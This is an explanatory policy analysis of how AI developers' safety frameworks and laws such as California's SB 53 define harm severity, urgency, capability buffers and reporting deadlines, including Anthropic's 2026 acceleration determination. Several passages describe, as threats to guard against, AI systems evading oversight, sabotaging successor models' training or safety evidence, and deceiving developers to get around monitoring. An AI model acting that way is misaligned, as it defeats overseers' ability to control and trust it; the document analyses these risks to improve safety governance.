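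The evidence is mixed on how much false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when that share was one standard deviation higher. But a 2019 survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, found that the actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether people took protective action. It also didn't match people's impressions of how often warnings were false.

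The first study measured casualties but not why people were hurt, while the second relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour. Together they give officials a reason to reduce false alarms, but not a good estimate of how many lives that would save. They don't justify withholding a warning when a tornado is likely and people have only minutes to reach shelter.

### What AI governance lacks

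These systems work as well as they do because people can measure the hazards. Forecasters have radar and river gauges, nuclear operators have pressure and temperature readings, and astronomers can track asteroids. AI developers can test a model's abilities, but they have no instrument for measuring how close somebody is to misusing them.

Warning services, like hospitals, have long records. The background rate in the Palermo formula, for example, is based largely on the Moon's craters, which preserve evidence of billions of years of impacts. AI developers have a much shorter record, and it is also a weaker guide because each new model may behave differently from the last.

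The route from hazard to harm is also much better known for natural hazards than for AI. An earthquake alert can carry the same instruction every time ("Drop, Cover, Hold On") because engineers know how shaking injures people. A dangerous AI ability might lead to harm through a criminal, a careless company or the model's own actions, and each would need a different response. AI developers also can't name the day of a possible attack, whereas astronomers can usually name the day an asteroid might hit, even when the chance is tiny.

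Tornado forecasters can also learn from their mistakes more easily than AI developers can, because a warning can't stop a tornado from forming. If a developer strengthens its safeguards after a warning and no attack follows, it may never learn whether the warning was false or the safeguards worked.

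## How capability thresholds describe severity

To explain why a capability threshold calls for stronger safeguards, a developer has to describe the harm the capability could cause. OpenAI describes it by the number of deaths and the dollar value of the damage, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly use words such as "severe" and "catastrophic".

### Two figures from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. (This is the April 2025 definition; OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026.) OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses much lower figures. Its risks of severe harm include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion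 of damage or losses, in a single incident.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | More than 50 deaths |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion |
| Must it be one incident? | No | Yes |

If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the first definition requires about 40 times as many deaths as the second, or 200 times as much economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 300 hospital patients would be severe under the second definition, but not under the first unless it also injured thousands of people or did enormous economic damage. OpenAI says the definitions may differ because the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own approach to the most serious risks, which can go beyond what the law requires. An employee who reports a "severe" risk therefore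 has to specify which definition applies.

The second figure differs from the first in more than size, because it applies to a single incident. If criminals used a model to carry out 30,000 separate attacks that cost $10 million each, the total of $300 billion would be severe under the Preparedness Framework, but no single attack would come near $1 billion. OpenAI could still count the attacks under the second document, which gives its figure as one example of severe harm.

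The figures also imply different exchange rates between lives and money. If the human harm and the financial loss in each definition are equally severe, the first document equates one death or grave injury with about $100 million, and the second equates one death with $20 million. OpenAI may just have chosen round numbers, but anyone ranking a deadly attack against an expensive one will need such a rate.

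The two documents describe dangerous abilities in almost the same words, even though their severity figures are far apart. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The Frontier Governance Framework uses nearly identical wording for its Tier 2, and the top levels, "Critical" and Tier 3, also match. These descriptions cover what a model could help someone do but not how many people might die, and a novice with a known poison could kill five people or 5,000.

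OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ in more than severity. It defines High capabilities as those that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical capabilities as those that could open a new kind of route. In biology and chemistry, the risk it lists for the High level is that attacks with known weapons will become more likely and more frequent. The risk for the Critical level is mainly about severity, since it is a new threat that could cause millions of deaths.

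Harms outside the tracked categories can also be worse than those inside them. The same revision moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A nuclear explosion could easily exceed OpenAI's figure for severe harm.

### Why developers set a high bar

OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic also wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Google DeepMind says safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, to balance safety with innovation.

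These are good reasons for reserving the most drastic responses for the worst harms. The 2025 Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a company did this for every possible million-dollar loss, it would build almost nothing. But a high threshold is a poor guide to what staff should deal with first. The attack on the hospitals falls below OpenAI's higher figure, yet someone may have to stop it tonight. The high threshold does little harm if the company's other safety work has deadlines for such cases.

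Anthropic sets perhaps the highest bar and doesn't give a general figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it is concerned with events whose consequences are at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The comparison conveys the scale better than an adjective would, but the pandemic killed millions of people, closed schools and disrupted economies for years, so assessors could disagree about whether a weapon that caused only one of these effects would be comparable.

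### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely when its risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people couldn't already cause the same outcome with older tools. The outcome must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that once it happens, people either feel the severe harms immediately or have no feasible way to remedy them. OpenAI added these criteria in the April 2025 version of its framework, according to the change log, and credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with partly informing them.

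The first half of this criterion is about onset time and the second is about irreversibility. The two are joined by "or", so a harm needs to meet only one. The examples in this table are invented.

| | People can remedy the harm | People cannot remedy the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **People feel it at once** | Meets the criterion: an attack closes a country's banks for a week | Meets the criterion: an explosion at a chemical plant kills thousands |
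| **People feel it later** | Does not meet it: false entries slowly corrupt a pension system, but good backups exist | Meets the criterion: an untreatable infection spreads for months before anyone falls ill |

The "or" makes sense because nobody can rely on responding after the event in any of the three cases that meet the criterion. The banks will have lost a great deal before engineers can reopen them, and doctors can't cure the infection. People have to prevent such harms, which is the purpose of a capability threshold. By contrast, the pension fund has time to repair its records afterwards.

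The criterion leaves out the time until the event. The explosion counts as instantaneous whether it might happen tomorrow or in ten years, and the pathogen case meets the criterion whether its safeguards take six months or three years to build. OpenAI deals with urgency in a separate clause, which allows its safety advisers to review a report quickly when a severe risk is developing fast but doesn't set a deadline for the review.

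The criterion also leaves out how long the remedy takes. Suppose a pension fund will start missing payments 12 months after someone corrupts its records, and restoring the records takes four months. The fund can prevent the missed payments only if it notices the corruption within eight months. If the restoration takes 18 months, it will finish six months late even if it starts on the first day. A remedy exists in both cases, but whether it is "feasible" depends on how long it takes, how soon the harm begins, and how quickly someone notices the corruption.

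### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the hardest test of the criterion, because its harms tend to build up gradually and people can often counter them. The revision that introduced the five criteria also removed persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't specify which criteria they failed. It cited its definition of severe harm and the need for society-wide solutions.

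A reader can't tell from this whether OpenAI considers the harms too small, too slow or too easy to remedy. If they are too small, the company could reconsider once models become more persuasive, but if they are large and slow, it should already be watching for them to accumulate.

There is a reasonable case for handling persuasion separately, because a company can close the accounts behind an influence campaign and journalists can expose it. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release may deal with these risks better than testing it beforehand. If a campaign needs months to change people's minds, monitoring may catch it in time.

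This can go wrong with an election. Suppose a campaign spreads false claims for ten months before the vote. The harm is slow during those months, and people can still correct the claims. After the vote, there may be no lawful way to hold it again, and the winner could govern for years. An assessor who looked at the campaign in its second month might put it in the one cell of the table that doesn't meet the criterion, even though the time left to protect the vote ends on a known date.

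OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers four risk categories: cyberattacks; loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the first three, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

Google DeepMind also calls its work on manipulation exploratory, but has set a threshold for it. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in harm on a severe scale. The company mentions the harm's "lower velocity" only as a reason against very costly security for the model's weights. This is clearer than OpenAI's approach because a harm can be slow and still be listed as severe.

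The speed of a harm is still a questionable guide to how securely model weights should be protected. Once thieves have copied a manipulative model, it is too late to prevent the theft, even if the manipulation takes two years. Google DeepMind's other reason, that society has defences against manipulation, is stronger because those defences could still work after a theft. The slower harm seems to make little difference in practice, since the company recommends the same security level for manipulation as for its cyber and biological thresholds.

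### Google DeepMind's two tiers

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". It doesn't quantify "significant" or "severe".

Google DeepMind says the new levels capture significant risks that may appear "at a lower capability threshold". This description combines two claims, that the model is less capable and that the harm is smaller. Both are often true together, since a weaker model usually gives an attacker less help. But the two Tracked levels that the company has defined differ in how they relate capability to harm.

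The first concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It and the corresponding Critical level both describe a model that helps people with low to medium resources, and they differ mainly in the harm that could follow, so they form a real severity scale. Suppose one model helps a novice make a poison that could kill 30 people, and another helps the novice grow a contagious virus. The two models might need similar skill, but the second could do far more damage. An evaluator who measures only how much the novice's work improves can't tell which level applies.

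A model reaches the second Tracked level, for stealth and situational awareness, when it knows enough about its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The phrase "cannot rule out" describes the evidence, not how bad the harm would be. The model's ability is low at this level, and the chance of harm may be too, but losing control of an AI system could still be disastrous.

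Google DeepMind's framework places severe misalignment risks at higher levels of capability, perhaps because the company believes models at this level can't yet do severe damage. That may be true of a model that drafts emails, but the harm a model can do also depends on what it has access to. Even a mediocre model could do more harm than a much more capable one if only the mediocre model had access to a power grid's controls.

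The tier affects how Google DeepMind responds. A model at a Critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that its risks are acceptable, and only Critical levels have alert thresholds to give early warning. If Google DeepMind underestimates a harm because the model isn't very capable, the company may lose both protections.

The Critical levels for misuse also refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but Google DeepMind doesn't specify whether the attack itself or the expected harm has to be severe. Suppose a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The attack would be extremely severe, but the expected number of additional deaths is 100.

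### Sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe

One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately able to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. A system reaches the threshold when its sabotage could plausibly result in "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with its successors' training or the evidence about their safety.

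The sabotage might not hurt anyone on the day it happens. But if it raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%, and that catastrophe would kill ten million people, it adds 200,000 expected deaths that a count of the day's casualties would not include.

The threshold therefore describes the harm partly as a change in likelihood, which is hard to avoid because that change is what the sabotage achieves. An assessor should still record the size of the catastrophe separately from the rise in its probability. Otherwise readers may disagree about what "substantially" means. An increase from 1% to 3% triples the risk but adds only two percentage points, and Anthropic doesn't say how large a rise it means.

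"Irreversibly" also has an unusual meaning here, because it refers to the odds rather than the deaths. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally go undetected. If engineers find a flaw that an AI system has planted in its successor's training data, they can remove the flaw and retrain the successor.

Suppose engineers have 90 days to repair a sabotaged successor model before they use it to help train another model, which could inherit the flaw. If the repair takes 30 days, they can wait at most 60 days before starting, even if the catastrophe would be ten years away. The case combines a long onset time with a short window for repair, which the engineers can use only if they know about the sabotage.

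### Limits on risk per year

A developer or regulator could also set a limit on risk itself, which the Frontier Model Forum considers the most direct kind of threshold. For example, a regulator might require that a model have no more than a 0.1% chance per year of causing an event that kills more than 1,000 people. This limit usefully states severity and likelihood separately, but it treats an event that kills 1,001 people the same as one that kills ten million.

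If the yearly probability *r* stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is:

chance over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A model that stayed at the 0.1% limit for 30 years would therefore have about a 3% chance of causing at least one such event.

When a danger already exists and stays constant, its yearly rate shows how much risk a delay adds. If a released model has a 1% chance a year of enabling a deadly attack and a new filter would remove that risk, each month of delay adds about 0.08 percentage points to the chance of an attack. A high yearly rate may not measure urgency when the danger has yet to appear or is changing.

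The yearly rate is misleading when the danger is in the future. Suppose a second model is three years away and would have a 5% chance a year of enabling an equally deadly attack. Its safeguards would remove the risk but take three years to build.

| | Released model | Future model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk this year | 1% | 0% |
| Risk per year after three years, without safeguards | 1% | 5% |
| Risk added by delaying the safeguards for a month | about 0.08 points | about 0.42 points |

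A regulator who looked only at this year's risk would act on the released model and ignore the future one, although a month's delay on the future one adds five times as much risk. If the future model's safeguards took only six months to build, the same delay would add no risk, because they would still be ready in time. The yearly rates would be the same however long the safeguards took to build.

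### A proposed common scale

Developers also use the same name for different levels of severity, so an official who hears that a model is "critical" needs to know which company made it. Google DeepMind's Critical level for biological and similar threats covers help for people with low to medium resources. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is High, because OpenAI reserves Critical for models that help experts create highly dangerous new threats or that can carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help.

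*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would give the industry a common hazard scale. Federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST and the Department of Energy's national laboratories, would define the levels and the safeguards each requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not manipulation. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its risk.

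The proposal is modeled on the hazard categories for American nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and laboratories at level 4 handle agents such as the Ebola virus. A laboratory can look up the level for a virus and install the right equipment before it accepts a sample. It doesn't need a separate measure of urgency, because it can refuse the sample until the equipment is ready.

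An AI developer creates the hazard by training the model, and may not know the model's level until it runs the tests. By then it may be too late to start on safeguards that take years to build. The proposal's examiners could find such a problem earlier, because they would review safeguards while a company is still building its model. But the levels would only specify which safeguards the developer needs. To decide when to start on them, the developer would also need to estimate how long they take to build and when a model is likely to reach the level that requires them.

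## Lead time before a threshold is reached

A safety buffer is the margin below a capability threshold. It gives enough notice only if models take longer to cross the buffer than the developer needs to detect the warning and build the safeguards.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set the buffer at a factor of six in effective compute and the interval between tests at three months. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the methods. For example, a company that triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms has increased its effective compute ninefold. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it might become dangerous.

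Designing such a test requires predicting what a model with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions in the future.

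Anthropic had also finished its latest round of tests three days late, because its staff wanted more time for elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The revised policy extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of the tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Poor elicitation can also shrink a buffer. If a test makes a model look half as capable as it is, a sixfold buffer is really threefold. Longer intervals may improve the tests, but they also let models improve further before anyone checks.

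By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but wrote that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. The company had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This promise gave it some protection against a wrong decision, because it did part of the safety work without first having to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

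### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets its margin according to its testing schedule rather than as a fixed multiple. Its alert thresholds are meant to be triggered when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next assessment, and the company adjusts them if progress speeds up.

Suppose the company can measure an ability as a number and tests it every six months. If the ability doubles every six months, an alert at half the critical level is low enough. If it doubles every three months, the alert has to be at a quarter of the critical level:

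alert level = critical level ÷ 2^(test interval ÷ doubling time)

This margin covers the wait for the next test but leaves nothing for the response. A model just below the alert level in January would be close to the critical level in July, when the company tests again. If the safeguards take another six months, they will be six months late. A developer that wants to be sure of finishing in time has to include the lead time as well:

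buffer size = 2^((test interval + lead time) ÷ doubling time)

### How long a buffer lasts

The best public figures for a doubling time come from METR, which measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that this horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026.

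A sixfold increase takes about 2.6 doublings, so a sixfold margin lasts about 2.6 times the doubling time. The middle row of the table uses a doubling time of 135 days, which ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave for the first part of 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Period | Doubling time | How long a sixfold margin lasts | Growth between tests six months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
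| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | about 18 months | 1.8 times |
| January to August 2025 | about 4.4 months | about 11 months | 2.6 times |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | about 9 months | 3.2 times |

With tests every three months and a doubling time of seven months, ability would have grown by a factor of only about 1.3 between tests. Faster progress and the longer interval together raise that factor to 3.2.

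The developer doesn't get the full nine months of notice. If a model enters the buffer the day after a test, the developer finds out at the next test, six months later, and has a little over three months left. Safeguards that take six months to build would then be almost three months late. At the older pace, the developer would have had 12 months left and could have finished the safeguards six months early.

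The second formula gives the buffer the developer would have needed. With tests every six months and a six-month lead time, the buffer is about tenfold at the current pace and about 3.3-fold at the older one. If the safeguards take three years, as in the pathogen case, it has to be about 3,300-fold. It is hard to imagine a test on today's model giving reliable information about one 3,300 times as capable, so a developer with such a long lead time has to rely on forecasts.

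These figures are illustrative. Anthropic's factor of six applied to effective compute, and nobody has a fixed rule for converting that into task length, so a sixfold increase might lengthen the tasks a model can do by more or less than six times. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so they are weak evidence about how fast models are improving at helping with biology.

### Thresholds that are speeds

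Some thresholds describe how fast AI is improving rather than what a model can do. OpenAI has one at its Critical level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace has to last several months.

OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator because it can observe the pace only after the progress has happened. If "several months" means 12 weeks, OpenAI would have gone through three generations of models by the time it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. That much progress would have taken 60 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI also has a leading indicator, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. Either indicator is enough to meet the threshold, so the company could reach the Critical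 level before it sees any change in the pace.

Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as it would make in two at the baseline rate. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. A company progressing at double speed would therefore achieve a roughly 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the research effort may produce less than twice the progress. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the rate of progress, after readers pointed out that its earlier wording could mean either.

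The new pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help, over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic would also meet the threshold if it had models that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost.

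A speed threshold is closer to a measure of urgency than any of the thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks. In the pathogen case, if progress doubles in speed, the models arrive in 18 months instead of three years and slack falls from zero to minus 18 months, even though the pathogen is no deadlier. Anthropic gives a similar reason for the threshold, saying that faster AI research could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. The threshold still leaves out lead time, so a company that crosses it knows its deadlines are moving closer but has to work out separately which ones it will miss.

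### Is progress speeding up?

METR staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They examined internal test results, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

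The public part of the evidence relies on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's model scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

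METR was more confident about the acceleration than about its cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

The estimate also depends on whether it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only public models could explain the data as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. The scores of internal models make that explanation hard to defend. An official who relies on public releases may therefore notice an acceleration later than the company does.

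Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own work, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of model ability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually high score for one of its models to more computing power and organisational investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, seemed to give AI more credit in an interview that The News International reported on November 29. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

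Both companies' findings could be right, since one may have automated more of its research than the other. METR's time horizons are useful here because they cover public models from several developers. Their doubling time has roughly halved. Overall, progress on well-defined software and research tasks has probably sped up, but the evidence is weaker on how much of this is due to AI and whether messier work is speeding up as well.

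It is also uncertain whether the acceleration will continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first link is much stronger than before. The second link is less certain because researchers need computing power for their experiments, and extra labour is of little use while they wait for it. A twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of computing power hasn't stopped them yet, but it could later. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that a runaway acceleration would follow.

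### Anthropic's determination of November 2026

Anthropic had been assessing this threshold for most of 2026. In May, METR (2026) criticised the reasoning in the company's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about how employees used the models. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before being able to automate it fully. METR still agreed, based on other evidence that had appeared since, that the risk of catastrophe from the models was very low.

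Anthropic assessed acceleration in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and according to Zinner found signs of a speed-up by a factor of less than two. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July, although METR considered it plausible that it had. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's later estimate, so measurement alone could not have settled the question.

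The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described the model's effect on the pace of research as "in line with current trends". That is reassuring only if the current trend is still normal. If AI has already doubled the pace of research, a model that maintains the doubled pace is also in line with the trend. Anthropic's policy therefore uses a baseline from before AI contributed much.

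Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its risks to investors. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it acknowledged that this had already happened. According to Zinner, the amendment also stated that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

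Some outsiders thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 6, the day after METR published its estimate of a doubled pace, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed it as the policy defines it. Cotra works at METR but hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

In the Mythos 5.2 system card, published on November 9, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier. METR (2026) had tested the model for the other way of meeting the threshold and thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Those observations dated from September 23, almost seven weeks before the card came out.

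On November 10, in a second amendment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and expected future models instead of current ones. The policy allows this because Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubled pace. Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The card and the filing are compatible, but the card is poorly suited to the decision because the pace of research depends on all the models a company uses, how many copies it runs and what its staff do with them. A company could release a series of models, correctly find that none of them doubled the pace by itself, and still double it with all of them together. Someone has to assess the company as a whole, and in November that assessment appeared in a document for investors. Zinner found no separate announcement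 in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### What the determination set in motion

Anthropic had linked several safety projects to this threshold. It planned ambitious research into securing its systems against the best-resourced attackers. It also planned to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, a state it calls "eyes on everything". Its plans also included regular alignment assessments, externally reviewed risk reports, and an internal team that could find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bug bounty programme.

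The last of these gives a real example of a lead time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company set the goal on February 19, 2026, with a target date of January 1, 2027. It was only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem. It finished on October 6, about seven and a half months after setting the goal and five weeks before the determination. If Anthropic had waited for the determination on November 10 to begin, the same work would have lasted until late June 2027. By then, at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of the tasks its models could handle would have more than quadrupled.

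Other preparations were not ready. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic announced work on a policy about how fast AI should be developed. Anthropic treats this as a separate question from which models are too dangerous to release. The policy is due more than two months after Anthropic decided the pace had reached its threshold.

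Besides delaying its next training run, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), published on November 30. The pause came 20 days after the determination, but the timing alone doesn't show that the determination caused it.

### Should a forecast be enough?

The main argument for acting on a forecast is that evidence about the speed of progress arrives late. A benchmark result measures a finished model, and the research behind that model happened months earlier. METR's estimate used about a year of data on the faster trend, and its confidence interval still ran from well below a twofold speedup to well above it. If a company waits 12 months to confirm that its pace has doubled and then spends 7.5 months building a safeguard, the safeguard will be ready 19.5 months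 after the acceleration began. By then, the company will have made as much progress as it would have made in 39 months at its old pace.

The main argument against relying on a company's forecast is that outsiders can't check it. Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its investigation, but redactions prevented it from publishing them. An outsider who disputes a test result can ask for the test to be repeated, but has little to examine when a company reports an expectation. A company that is about to sell shares may also want to look fast to investors and safe to regulators, so its announcements could be biased in either direction.

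Forecasts can also be too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who gave the 2025 doubling time above, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate was 1.9. A company that relied only on forecasts like his would have concluded that the threshold was far away. Anthropic's wording partly protects against this mistake because an observed doubling is enough even if nobody predicted it, but the observation may come a year late.

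How much evidence a company needs should depend on the action it would trigger. Better logs and a stronger testing team are useful even if the acceleration never comes, so a plausible forecast is enough to justify starting on them. Stopping a training run does much more harm if the forecast is wrong, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence, unless waiting for it would use up all the slack. In either case, the company should publish a date with the forecast. Without one, "We expect to double our pace" could mean next month or in two years, and nobody can calculate how much slack is left. If publishing the reasoning would help competitors, the company could share it with outside reviewers in confidence.

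### Shared checks

Anthropic sets a threshold at double the old rate of progress, while OpenAI's lagging indicator requires five times the old rate. If both companies were progressing at three times the old rate, Anthropic would have passed its threshold but OpenAI would not. A government that received reports from both might conclude that only Anthropic was accelerating.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which is not yet law, has a category for AI self-improvement. That category could give American officials a reason to ask every developer the same questions. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but would not set binding federal safety standards.

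OpenAI has proposed shared checks at successive thresholds. A series of thresholds can give more notice than a single one, because each crossing serves as a warning about the next and a new estimate of how fast models are advancing. If models take eight months to go from the first threshold to the second and four months from the second to the third, developers can see that they have less time than they planned for.

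The spacing between thresholds has to suit the testing schedule. At METR's current doubling time, task length grows about 3.2 times in six months. If thresholds were only a factor of two apart and developers tested twice a year, a model could pass two thresholds between tests. To prevent this, developers would have to space the thresholds more than 3.2 times apart or test more often. With tests every three months, a factor of two would be enough, because task length grows only about 1.8 times in that period.

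## Reporting deadlines after an AI incident

A developer may have 24 hours or 15 days to report an AI incident, depending on the law and the kind of incident. Most of the deadlines depend on the kind of harm that has already happened, and only the shortest ones, in California and New York, explicitly depend on future harm.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

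- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count)

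A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

This definition is mainly a severity test. A developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is the same whether a runaway model has broken one person's arm or killed 5,000 people, and it doesn't depend on how much danger remains. The most likely purpose of the 15 days is to give the developer time to find out what happened.

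The law gives the developer only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if the developer discovers that the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". This is a test of urgency, because two incidents that have done the same harm can have different deadlines if only one of them poses that risk. But the test applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so, as with American phone alerts, a high value on one measure can't make up for a low value on another.

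The urgency test also leaves out lead time. Suppose a failure will kill people in five days, and the authorities need four days to prevent the deaths. The developer has one day to warn them, but the statute doesn't define "imminent", and a danger five days away may not qualify. If it doesn't, the developer could lawfully report the incident ten days after the deaths. The test also covers only physical harm, so the deadline wouldn't be shortened if thousands of people were going to lose their savings tomorrow.

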